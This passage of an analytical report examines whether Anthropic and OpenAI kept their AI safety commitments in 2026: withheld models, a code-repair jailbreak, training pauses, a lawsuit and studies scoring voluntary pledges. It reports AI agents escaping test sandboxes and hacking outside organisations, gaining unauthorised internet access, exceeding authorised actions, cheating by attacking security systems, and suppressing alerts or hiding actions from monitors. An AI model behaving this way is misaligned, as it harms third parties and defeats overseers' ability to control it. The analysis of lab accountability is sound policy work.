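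Anthropic therefore kept Mythos Preview off general sale and set up Project Glasswing, which gave cybersecurity companies access so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. OpenAI had similarly held back GPT-2 because it worried about what people might do with convincing text, but the danger from Mythos was much better established because the model had already found vulnerabilities.

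Amodei wrote that releasing the model to everyone would have been "much more economically rational", and that Anthropic had probably given up a significant part of its several-month lead. He said many companies had secured their systems as a result, but gave no figures.

A shortage of computing power might also explain why Anthropic limited the number of Mythos users. Its annual recurring revenue rose from $9 billion at the start of the year to $30 billion by early April, and it could hardly have added computers that fast. If Anthropic lacked the capacity to offer Mythos to everyone, it gave up less by withholding the model than Amodei suggests. But a company short of computing power would normally give it to the customers who pay most, so a shortage doesn't explain why Anthropic chose users for their work on security.

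Cost is a weaker explanation. Even if Mythos was so expensive to run that few customers would have wanted it, Anthropic could have put it on sale at a high price and let them decide. Records of Anthropic's capacity in April, and of what its sales staff wanted to do with the model, would help show whether cost or capacity would have stopped a general release anyway.

Publicity is harder to dismiss as a motive, because the warnings about Mythos also advertised it and Anthropic filed confidentially for its stock market listing on 1 June. But Anthropic kept Mythos from most customers for four months, a long time to withhold a product for publicity, and the public had not heard of it for roughly the first two. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of Anthropic, accepted that its restraint had been expensive. He also thought that in several of the cases Amodei listed, other considerations had forced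 the company's decision in ways the public could not see.

Concern about misuse probably delayed the general release of Mythos. The Responsible Scaling Policy is less likely to have done so, because Anthropic had just abandoned its promise not to deploy models without adequate safeguards, and Amodei explained the delay by the benefits to defenders, without mentioning the policy. The decision fits the company's founding purpose of developing AI responsibly, but many other decisions about Mythos would have fit it too.

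### Fable 5 and the government's suspension

The restraint ended in June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Amodei said Anthropic had stronger safeguards against hacking by then, so by his account it had met its condition for release. Fable 5 would refuse a plain request to hack a server. Competition may also have mattered, because other models were catching up at finding software flaws.

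Within days the White House used export controls to shut down Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #173*, the order came at 5:23 p.m. on a Friday. Officials had learned from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. When they called Amodei, he tried to explain why he saw no need to withdraw the model, and they complained that he wasn't taking the problem seriously.

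The jailbreak consisted of asking Fable 5 to fix a piece of code. To repair a security flaw, the model has to find it, and a user who sees the repair can work out how to attack any copy that still has the flaw. Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic could not block this without removing much of Fable's ability to program. He added that Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could easily find the weaknesses used in the demonstration, so it is unclear what the suspension prevented.

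The suspension lasted about 18 days. The government imposed it and Amodei had argued against it, so it isn't evidence that a commitment constrained Anthropic. Anthropic had earlier waited for safeguards before releasing the model, but a user could get round them with an ordinary request. This makes "until the safeguards were ready" a less definite condition than it sounds. It doesn't show that Anthropic released the model too early, since it's possible that no amount of waiting would have solved the problem.

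The episode is also weak evidence against the publicity theory. The Next Web wrote that no company had seen its own warnings "turned against it quite so brutally". In the same month, Amodei had published an essay arguing that the government should be able to block the release of dangerous models.

### Training pauses in the summer

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude had hacked three organisations during security tests. The company had found the break-ins by reviewing 141,000 test runs, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic first told Congress that the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals, but later backed away from that explanation.

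A month after the disclosure, Anthropic revealed that it had paused training in some environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the sealed-off systems meant to stop a model from reaching the outside world. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and gave safeguard and security work to researchers who normally do pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its usual work.

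Almost any company would have done some of this, because Anthropic's software had broken into other people's computers. That exposed the company to lawsuits, and continuing without better sandboxes would have risked another break-in. Anthropic also stopped work on new features, which went further than fixing the faulty tests, so its concern for safety may have made the response broader than the law or its customers required. But the pauses covered only some environments, and Anthropic said in the same post that the whole industry needed a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing".

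### The call for pacing and the prospectus

Amodei (2026) made a more urgent version of this argument on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He proposed three steps: evaluators embedded in AI companies, joint action by democratic governments and industry, and cooperation with China. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for others, and has since brought in evaluators from organisations including METR. But Mowshowitz says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full "employee-like access" the companies promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

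Ten days after the essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller* reports the company's explanation that its call to slow down concerned future models able to automate AI research completely. This position is coherent, but someone who had read only the sentence about slowing down would not have guessed it.

Anthropic's business gave it strong reasons not to slow down alone. A draft of its prospectus described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models as necessary to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. More than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old (TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*). Mowshowitz (2026) studied the version filed on 26 October and concluded in *Anthropic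 Files Its S-1* that, apart from the embedded evaluators, pacing was "not something they will do on their own". The filing does leave some room for acting alone, as Anthropic warns investors in it that its precautions "could slow our capability gains" if rivals accept fewer limits (quoted by TechCentral.ie).

### Pretraining postponed to January

Five weeks after filing the prospectus, Anthropic announced slightly more unilateral action. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) wrote that the company had postponed pretraining its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He still called a general pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable".

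Anthropic's six-week delay applies to a model it has not begun to pretrain. The company has separately held back some finished models, as Business Today reported in *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Many headlines described the six-week delay as a postponed release. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that Anthropic had put off the model's public release by six weeks, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* led with the paused releases.

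| What Anthropic is holding back | Until when | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of the next frontier model | January, or later if progress on safety is too slow | To protect model weights and improve alignment |
| General release of some new frontier models | When the misuse classifiers are good enough | The classifiers fall short of what more capable models need |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | No date given | To test it further and strengthen monitoring and controls |
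| Use of each new frontier model to improve its successors | 14 days after training | To slow the use of AI to build better AI |

The paused releases come closest to the original scaling policy, because Anthropic is again waiting for a safeguard before it sells a more capable model. Amodei did not say which models he meant or what score a classifier must reach, and Anthropic has kept updating its Mythos and Fable models in recent months. Outsiders will therefore struggle to tell whether Anthropic meets its own standard before it resumes the releases.

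Amodei said that no incident or suspected incident had prompted the pretraining delay. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. The company had also fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Smaller research projects are continuing.

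Some of this work protects Anthropic's business as well as the public. A thief who copied the model's weights could misuse them or sell them to a competitor, and any software company that found 18,000 security problems would want to fix them. Amodei was also asking Congress to make every frontier developer meet similar standards, and his case would be more convincing if Anthropic already met them. Raising the price of the stock offering is a less likely motive, because Anthropic announced the delay 11 days after its shares began trading.

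Anthropic's September essay calling for pacing may have worked as a commitment, even though it set no dates and no published rule required the company to wait until January. Having released Opus 5.5 so soon after the essay, Anthropic would have looked insincere if it had kept to its schedule again. But the evidence for the original schedule is Amodei's own statement. If Anthropic wasn't going to be ready in November anyway, it gave up nothing by waiting. The embedded evaluators might be able to check this.

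Amodei argued that six weeks is "substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem worried. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, although other news may have moved them. METR had recently estimated, according to the same report, that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if that progress had stopped completely for six weeks, Anthropic would have lost less than a quarter of a year's progress at the faster rate.

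The delay shows that Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus was too strict, but its short length mostly supports him. Amodei wants the law to keep a much more capable new model out of capabilities research for 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is voluntarily trying 14 days, less than a quarter of the shorter period, and it exempts safety and security work once a model is cleared for internal use. Amodei said the company might extend the wait over time.

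## OpenAI's training pauses and shelved model, 2026

Anthropic had dropped its promise to stop training unsafe models before most of its delays began. OpenAI still had a similar rule when it paused work on its most capable models in August and September 2026. Its Preparedness Framework requires it to halt development of any model that reaches a "Critical" level of danger until it has worked out what safeguards such a model needs. But OpenAI's agents had also just broken into other organisations' computers, which gave the company reasons to pause unrelated to the framework.

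### What the Critical level requires

OpenAI published the first version of the policy, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025. The revised version covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It deals only with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

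Each category has two thresholds: High, for models that make an existing danger significantly worse, and Critical, for models that could create an unprecedented one. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems from only a general goal.

OpenAI can develop a model rated High under suitable security controls, but it can't release the model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model rated Critical needs such safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. Until OpenAI has specified what would meet a Critical standard, it must "halt further development".

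The framework doesn't define that standard. Its appendix gives examples of safeguards for High models only, and OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any model became Critical. Even for High models, OpenAI decides how much risk is too much. The blog AI Lab Watch complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify how certain OpenAI has to be that the safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

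OpenAI's managers also apply the rules. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee whose members they appoint, makes recommendations, but the chief executive or someone he designates decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

### Pausing and releasing Astra

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), they also hacked four other services. In response, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its most capable models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It soon allowed code execution again under tighter restrictions, then checked each type of work separately before letting it resume.

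On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that a forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, was Critical in cybersecurity, a conclusion it had reached the night before. Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI introduced stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access, and paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them.

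Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a wider pause. For two weeks, OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it for doing tasks well) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. Fortune reported that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued. In TIME, Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company had also shifted resources towards safety.

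OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after setting new safety and security requirements for it. Four days later, *Path to Astra* (2026) designated Astra OpenAI's first Critical model. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

OpenAI nevertheless concluded that Astra was safe enough to release. In tests where people tried to trick the model into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks and the chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI designed and ran the tests itself. Astra also did not refuse about one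 in 12 forbidden requests, which left OpenAI's other filters to catch them.

OpenAI began to release Astra on 3 September. At first it gave the most advanced hacking abilities only to a small group of testers, and it planned to extend them to people defending computer systems. Ordinary customers got a more cautious product. OpenAI warned that the safeguards might wrongly interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The restriction had loosened somewhat by November. By then, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), OpenAI had opened a model called GPT-6 Cyber to customers in one of its restricted-access programmes.

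### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September, another research model still in training exploited a network configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and had made the pause public by 25 September.

On 28 September Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Within days OpenAI released a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol.

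OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Before restarting, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. Some escaped and reached the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports the company's claim that it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" without its monitors noticing, which does not rule out routes that would take more effort.

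### What the framework required

OpenAI sometimes did more than the framework required and sometimes, arguably, less.

| Step | What the framework required | What OpenAI decided |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning | A review of safeguards that don't seem to be working | To stop training as well |
| Partial pause of Astra work | Extra safeguards for a model likely to become Critical, and a halt if it became Critical before OpenAI had specified the standard | Which work could continue |
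| Largest run held until 28 August | The same, since OpenAI was holding back runs for future versions of Astra | When the new requirements were good enough |
| Limits on Astra's hacking abilities | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise severe harm | To restrict access in addition to training the model to refuse |
| September pause | Sufficient safeguards while developing any Critical model | To stop all its most capable models |
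| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | Sufficient safeguards before release | To withhold the model instead of relying on monitoring |

The framework does not require OpenAI to stop all frontier training after a break-in, so both general pauses were at least partly discretionary. OpenAI could have argued that better monitoring was enough while it repaired its test environments.

The partial pause of Astra is harder to reconcile with the framework. If Astra was Critical, OpenAI should have halted all further development until it had specified a Critical standard, but it continued any work that met its new controls. Its best defence is that on 7 August it had only failed to rule out the Critical level, and that the controls it introduced that day were the beginnings of such a standard. But it announced on 18 August that it would revise the framework, designated Astra Critical on 1 September, and was still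 writing its new rules on 28 September. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published that day, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said OpenAI was "working on a framework to codify these practices". OpenAI therefore seems to have reached the Critical level before updating its framework, although it had expected to update the framework first.

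The framework also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection, provided OpenAI says so publicly and stays more protective than that developer. OpenAI did not cite this exception when it explained Astra's release. The exception might not have applied, since Anthropic had added safeguards against hacking before releasing Fable 5 in June.

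### Whether the Charter or the nonprofit played a part

OpenAI did not mention the Charter in any of its three announcements about Astra. In the 18 August announcement, it restated its mission and called alignment research central to it, but it did not say that the mission required a pause. When it cited a rule as its reason, that rule came from the Preparedness Framework, a derived commitment.

The announcements also don't mention the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, which has the power to stop a release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a policy statement from 18 November, describes a process in which the Safety Advisory Group may review decisions like these and the committee oversees them. It is unclear whether either body acted in August or September. If the committee had blocked GPT-6.1 Astra against the managers' wishes, that would be the best evidence so far that the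 nonprofit controls the business in practice. Nothing OpenAI has published shows that the committee did so, and the managers could have made all of these decisions themselves.

### Why OpenAI stopped

The 7 August pause is the best evidence that the framework affected OpenAI's decisions, because evaluation results prompted it and the threshold they were measured against was more than a year old. OpenAI also expanded monitoring after deciding that Astra might be Critical. For models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it required its new monitoring only during reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools. For Astra, it required monitoring whenever anyone used the model with tools.

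The framework probably made OpenAI act sooner and apply stricter rules to Astra, though some pause seems likely anyway. OpenAI had just let its agents attack another company, and any developer in that position would be careful with a model that was even better at hacking, with or without a policy. OpenAI might also have welcomed the attention, since calling a model Critical advertises how capable it is. But without the framework, it would have had less reason to tell the public within a day, before it was sure of the result.

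The two-week pause in reinforcement learning has a simpler explanation. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the agents compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. Even a company without such principles would want to repair its network before running more of the same experiments, and to avoid lawsuits over further breaches.

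Publicity could explain the September pause. The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* reports that news of OpenAI's agents exceeding their tasks on US government websites emerged shortly before the pause became known. However, OpenAI says training resumed 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start at 20 September, the day the research model got online and several days before the public heard about it. If that date is right, OpenAI wasn't reacting to headlines about that incident, though it may have expected the incident to become public.

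By then OpenAI also had to worry about investigators. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described increased scrutiny of OpenAI and its competitors as early as August, and Congress and regulators took more interest over the following weeks. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena later that month. A company under investigation has good reason to show that it takes safety seriously, but this pressure better explains OpenAI's September decisions than those it made in July and early August.

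OpenAI's motive for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is the hardest to identify, because a model that exceeds its instructions is both dangerous and a bad product. A business that gives an agent access to its files wants it to stay within its task, so OpenAI might have withheld the model for purely commercial reasons. The framework did not clearly forbid a release, since it lets OpenAI rely on monitoring to stop harmful actions by High models that are not fully reliable, and OpenAI already monitored the first Astra this way. But OpenAI had called the first Astra its "most aligned model to date", and releasing a less obedient successor a month later would have been embarrassing. OpenAI did release GPT-6.1 Sol, which suggests that it was worried about GPT-6.1 Astra in particular.

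How the pauses ended is mild evidence in OpenAI's favour. OpenAI kept its training paused for nine days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, so it did not rush to match a competitor. It restarted after completing a security test and fixing the problems it found, as one would expect if it had stopped for safety reasons. But OpenAI set the conditions for restarting and judged whether it had met them.

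Later findings raise doubts about how good those conditions were. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI, reported vulnerabilities from a review earlier that year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. In early October OpenAI had reported that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

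Internal messages from these months could help distinguish between the possible motives. A late July email showing that a manager wanted to continue training but lost the argument because of the framework would be nearly conclusive evidence that the framework constrained the decision. Messages about lawsuits and repairs would support self-protection as the motive. No such records seem to be public, but the California case may eventually produce some, as Musk's lawsuit did.

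### What the restraint cost

OpenAI's two general pauses stopped much of its most advanced training for 14 and 11 days. Together they covered about a third of the 72 days between 21 July, when OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack, and 1 October, when it resumed training. OpenAI held the largest run for longer, but for at most 38 days if the hold began no earlier than the announcement. These figures overstate the lost progress, because smaller runs continued in August and some researchers could work on safety instead.

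OpenAI wrote in August that meeting the new standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave no total, but it estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. This cost continues after training resumes. ITHome reports that OpenAI also acknowledged in November that its new safety procedures slow down its releases.

The effect on revenue is much less certain. Work on existing products continued during the August pause, so OpenAI probably lost few sales immediately. It may have lost more by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which would have competed with Opus 5.5 in October. But it could still sell the first Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, so it lost only the extra revenue the new flagship would have earned. That extra revenue could have been small or even negative if customers would have rejected an agent that ignored its limits.

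OpenAI's pauses were shorter than Anthropic's later six-week postponement of pretraining for its next model. But OpenAI interrupted training that was under way or about to start, with expensive computers and staff committed, whereas Anthropic rescheduled a run that hadn't begun.

### Outside pressure after the restart

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI's business on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports an allegation that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them. OpenAI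 replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem that every major lab has identified. No court has ruled on the allegations.

Bonta is one of the two officials who can enforce OpenAI's obligations as a charity, but he brought this case under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. He could have used the same laws against a developer with no founding mission. The accusation that OpenAI misled people still gives its safety promises some legal weight, since a company that claims to test its models under strict control may be held liable if that claim is false.

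On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would become "embedded assessors". In September, Sam Altman had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI said that there are no standards yet for such arrangements and that it expected to deepen this one over time. Under the current terms, the assessors can examine some of OpenAI's safety claims but would struggle to find out why managers paused training or shelved a model.

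OpenAI set out its position on slowing development in an October policy paper, before Anthropic postponed its pretraining at the end of November. It called for labs to act together and for governments to change labs' incentives, monitor labs and encourage international cooperation. OpenAI promised concrete proposals for pacing "soon". It does not seem to have matched Anthropic's delay.

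## How often AI labs keep their public promises

Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms and OpenAI's training pauses are well known partly because the companies seemed to keep a promise, so these cases can't show how often companies keep promises. Measuring that requires starting with a list of promises and checking every company that made them. Several groups have done this for promises that AI companies made to governments in 2023 and 2024, and found evidence that the companies had kept slightly more than half. But most of the evidence came from the companies themselves, and many of the promises were easy to keep.

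### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had done by the end of 2024.

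The White House had worded the commitments loosely, so the researchers split them into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company includes its AI systems in its rewards for reporting security flaws. Two of the researchers independently answered every question for each company. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 answers and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. A company got a point only if it had published enough evidence itself, and the researchers ignored leaks and news reports.

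Companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%, and Apple scored lowest at 13%. Companies scored much higher on some commitments than on others.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images, for example with watermarks | 92% |
| Reporting publicly on models' abilities, limits and risks | 64% |
| Researching risks to society | 55% |
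| Sharing information about risks with governments and other companies | 53% |
| Red-teaming, or attacking one's own models to find dangers | 35% |
| Applying AI to society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights from theft | 23% |

The watermarking score is misleading because half the companies made no audio or image models, and most of those met the commitment without doing anything. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84%, still the best result in the study. Without watermarking, the overall average falls from 53% to 47%.

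The paper also gives a lower average, 17%, for protecting model weights. The difference seems to come from Palantir, which has no points in the text but full marks in the results table. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies published nothing that earned a point. Some may have good security but keep the details private so as not to help thieves.

The study therefore measures disclosure more than conduct, and a low score can mean a company kept its promise without disclosing it. The scoring could also be too generous, since Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company was also doing something that contradicted them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Nobody seems to have repeated the study with evidence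 from 2025 or 2026.

### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Four more companies joined later. Each framework was supposed to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. The companies also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds, as quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

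Twelve of the 20 companies had published a framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Six (01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI) had published nothing, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list that METR updates. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. So 60% of the companies kept their promise, or 70% if one counts IBM and Samsung.

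The companies promised to publish frameworks, so METR's count is an unusually reliable measure of whether they kept this promise. But it doesn't show whether a framework is any good or whether the company follows it. The Midas Project, a watchdog nonprofit, graded the signatories in February 2025, when their frameworks were due. It concluded that companies had fallen short but found that many of the published policies, including those of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, addressed serious risks such as biological weapons (Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*).

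*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI, made a more detailed comparison, judging the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The standard was deliberately demanding, and even a company that copied the best parts of every framework would have scored only 54%. The paper discloses that SaferAI had helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third.

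Stelling and colleagues scored only the text of the frameworks. They found that most companies used phrases like "may consider" for important steps such as pausing development. Commitments worded this way are hard to break. Anthropic's score is also out of date because it applies to the policy as it stood before the company weakened it in February 2026.

Very little research has tested whether companies follow their frameworks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this is partly because most frameworks are new, companies disclose little, and there are no standard outside audits.

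### The AI Safety Index

The most recent broad assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven AI researchers and governance experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents, test results and the companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The reviewers graded Anthropic C+ against an absolute standard of safety, not on how many promises it kept. A company could therefore keep a few modest promises perfectly and still fail. The index covers some conduct, including how models perform on safety benchmarks, but the companies wrote their own survey answers. Individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the reviewers disagreed. The Future of Life Institute also campaigns for AI regulation, which gives it an interest in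 showing that voluntary promises are inadequate.

The index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, and calls stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted the findings as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the grades do not reflect the training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic that summer or OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face in July.

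### Three promises that labs broke or seem to have broken

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to study how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. It pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. (Compute means processing power, mostly from specialised chips.) *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work who said the team never received anything close to this. OpenAI's leaders routinely rejected the team's requests for extra chips. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

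OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman replied publicly to Leike, thanking him and writing that OpenAI needed to "keep elevating our safety work", but Kahn reports no answer from them about the missing compute.

OpenAI could defend itself by pointing to the pledge's wording. It wrote in the announcement that it expected "many teams to contribute", so work outside Superalignment might count. The four years don't end until July 2027, and one of Kahn's sources said nobody had explained how to calculate the 20% or when the team would get it. OpenAI now has far more computing power than in 2023, so it could probably still deliver the promised amount with a small share of it. But the pledge was supposed to show how seriously OpenAI took the problem, and within a year OpenAI had closed the team it created to lead the work.

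Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI, their highest-scoring company, the point for advancing AI safety research, although it had reportedly failed to keep a much more specific promise on the same subject. The point was correct under their rules, because OpenAI had published some research and they did not use press reports.

Google fell short on disclosure in spring 2025, when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities and safety tests. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) on 2 April that Google had tested the model before releasing it and that the card was "forthcoming", but a week later Google still had not published one. If the spokesperson was right, Google was only late in reporting its safety work, but nobody outside the company could check. Google had scored 86% on public reporting in the White House study.

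xAI released Grok 4 without a model card in July 2025, although its framework promised to share evaluation results. According to Stelling and colleagues, the model also exceeded hacking thresholds that xAI had included in a draft of the framework. xAI removed those thresholds from the final version, which it published a month after the model. They were never more than a draft, so xAI did not break a promise by exceeding them. But a company that deletes an inconvenient rule can end up with a better record of compliance than one that keeps the rule and breaks it.

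### What outsiders don't hear about

The public record makes AI labs seem more faithful to their promises than they are, because labs tend to announce restraint that makes them look good and don't announce broken promises. OpenAI announced that it was withholding GPT-2, and Anthropic did the same with Mythos Preview. People who know about broken promises may also be afraid to talk. Kahn's sources insisted on anonymity partly because they feared losing their shares. OpenAI had required departing employees to sign agreements that let it take back their equity if they criticised the company. Altman said that he had not known about this term, that OpenAI had never enforced it and that he was having it changed.

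Other omissions from the public record make AI labs seem less faithful to their promises than they are. A team may drop a project because a policy forbids it, and nobody outside the company learns that the project existed. The ethics review that preceded Google's exit from the drone swarm contest became public only because Bloomberg saw the records. Anthropic apparently told nobody in 2022 that it was holding back Claude. Managers may also avoid proposing things they expect the policy to rule out, so even the company has no record of a refusal.

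The combined effect is easy to write down:

apparent odds = true odds × p/q,

where the odds are promises kept divided by promises broken, p is the chance that outsiders learn about a kept promise, and q is the chance that they learn about a broken one. Suppose labs keep 40% of the promises that become inconvenient, which gives odds of 0.67. If outsiders learn about half of the kept promises and a quarter of the broken ones, the odds double to 1.33 and labs seem to keep 57%. If outsiders learn about only a tenth of the kept promises, the odds fall to 0.27 and labs seem to keep 21%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real values of p and q.

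For the Seoul promise to publish a framework, p and q are both close to 1, because anyone can check whether the document exists. They are probably much lower for classified contracts and unreleased models, where keeping a promise can also require a lab to give up the most.

### Promises that cost little to keep

A company may score high for things it would have done anyway, so a high score doesn't show that its promises constrained it. All 16 companies in the White House study got the point for reporting what their models can do. Wang and colleagues note that the market already rewards this, since companies want to describe the products they sell. All 16 also got a point for belonging to a forum for sharing safety information, because they had joined a consortium run by the US government. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they had arrangements to share non-public information with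 the government.

The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September 2023. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fit the commitments better, so signing early probably did not make those companies more careful.

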